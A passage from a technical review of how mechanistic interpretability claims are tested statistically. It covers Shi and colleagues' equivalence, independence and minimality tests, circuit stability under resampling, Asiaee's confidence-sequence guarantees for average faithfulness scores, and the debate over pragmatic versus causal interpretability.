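Even a precisely worded claim rests on a limited number of prompts and on one circuit out of many candidates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often.
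- *Independence*: once an experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's performance.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, which they assume to be irrelevant.

They applied these tests to six circuits. The two compiled from Tracr programs passed all three. An induction circuit from a toy transformer passed independence and minimality, and another toy model's circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test.

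Those failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, regardless of the margin. A circuit would fail if its logit difference were 0.01 too low on every prompt, but would pass despite large errors if they were too high as often as too low. Passing the first two tests is also weak evidence, because it means only that the tests found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real departure.

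In a more lenient comparison, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole network. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. They removed the edges cumulatively, so edges that back each other up would not all be counted as unnecessary.

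For both IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit's edges did more damage than removing every edge in the network, as in the group knockouts of IOI heads, but only when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts rather than zeros. For IOI, the explanation may again be that the rest of the network favours the wrong name once the circuit is gone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit. Choosing the circuit whose removal does the most damage could leave out components that also matter.

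### How much circuits vary

Hypothesis tests assess a circuit that a search has already found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) instead studies whether the search would return the same circuit from slightly different data.

They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual pairs of prompts. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across pairs was about half the mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects from slopes, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Each exact effect has no measurement error for its pair, so the spread in the exact effects means that an edge matters more on some prompts than on others.

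Averaging over pairs reduces the resulting uncertainty. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent pairs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search keeps or drops each edge by comparing its average with a cutoff, so even small changes in the average can change which edges it keeps.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the circuit search on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72. The overlap was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average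 overlap between resampled searches exceeds 0.8.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven variants of the search produced IOI circuits whose overlap with the most typical one was as low as 0.071. However, those circuits had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full network on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability is therefore better evidence about failed searches than about how much good circuits would vary. The overlap measure also counts every edge equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may share a stable core even though their other edges change.

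### Guarantees for an average score

Asiaee's method gives guarantees for scores such as faithfulness or the proportion of a behaviour that a patch restores. The experimenter specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the method returns an interval that contains the score's true average with a stated probability, such as 95%.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of tests in advance. People who check the results after every batch and stop when they look good have more chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true average. In the simplest version, if δ is the permitted probability of error, the interval after n tests extends on each side of the observed average by

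√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The values of δₙ add up to δ over all n, so the total risk of error is at most δ however often the experimenter checks the results. After 2,000 tests, the 95% interval is ±0.070. If the number of tests had been fixed in advance, a comparable interval would be ±0.030.

Another version uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method excludes any value for which the gambler succeeds. The intervals become narrow when scores vary little. For IOI circuits, they were about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests.

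Experimenters who notice a failure often want to look for more like it, and the method allows this. They draw some interventions from the declared distribution and others from one that concentrates on suspected failures, then multiply each score by

w = (probability under the declared distribution) / (probability actually used).

If the experimenter makes an intervention twice as likely as declared, each of its results counts half as much, so the average still refers to the declared distribution. The experimenter may use all earlier results to choose the next intervention, but must keep drawing prompts at random from the declared distribution. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if the experimenter picks prompts because they look promising. It also doesn't cover the best of many circuits unless the experimenter corrects for the number tried. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by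 that number, or stating that the interval is optimistic.

In Asiaee's comparison on compressed image classifiers, adapting the choice of interventions to earlier failures took more tests than ordinary random sampling. It took a median of 118 tests instead of 88 to establish that one classifier had low fidelity, and 3,800 instead of 1,217 to establish that another had high fidelity.

The guarantee covers the average score, not the mechanism. On IOI, restoring 13 heads to the corrupted run recovered an estimated 97.2% of the clean behaviour, and restoring only the three name movers recovered an estimated 96.4%. Asiaee certified both as recovering at least 95%, the first after 357 prompt pairs and the second after 840. Because both sets passed, the certificates don't show which one is the circuit. The method also limits each score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean behaviour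 counts as a perfect recovery instead of an error.

A certified score also applies only to the declared interventions. Asiaee reduced a hidden layer in an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped random sets of the remaining units between inputs. The reduced network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped (about 26 simultaneous swaps), but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50% (about 128). A claim that an explanation is "faithful under interventions" is therefore incomplete without the number of interventions stacked. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

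### Judging interpretability by its uses

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs a complete causal account. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. They should then judge a method by its results on those tasks instead of by internal measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. By that standard, an ablation that reliably disabled a harmful behaviour would be a success even if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well.

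Joshi and colleagues reply that this position assumes what it is meant to avoid. Success on a proxy is informative about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the goal. They point to probes based on sparse autoencoders, which did well on one kind of data but failed on another. They argue that researchers could predict such failures before relying on the method if they knew the conditions under which their data are enough to identify a feature.

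Every step from a test to a new situation rests on an assumption, as the reply says, but the assumption doesn't have to concern the network's internal variables. An experimenter can try the ablation on paraphrases, new topics and deliberate attempts to defeat it without knowing what the ablated heads represent. Joshi and colleagues' guarantees also require conditions that may not hold in use, for instance that sentiment varied separately from topic in the data. The causal account has a clearer advantage when the situation of concern is rare or too dangerous to create, so that no proxy closely resembles the goal.

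Lin and Liu respond to the related view that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They would require disclosures only from papers that use causal language, and they say other papers can describe their results without it. Few patching studies could use this exemption, since even saying that an ablation weakened a behaviour is a causal claim.
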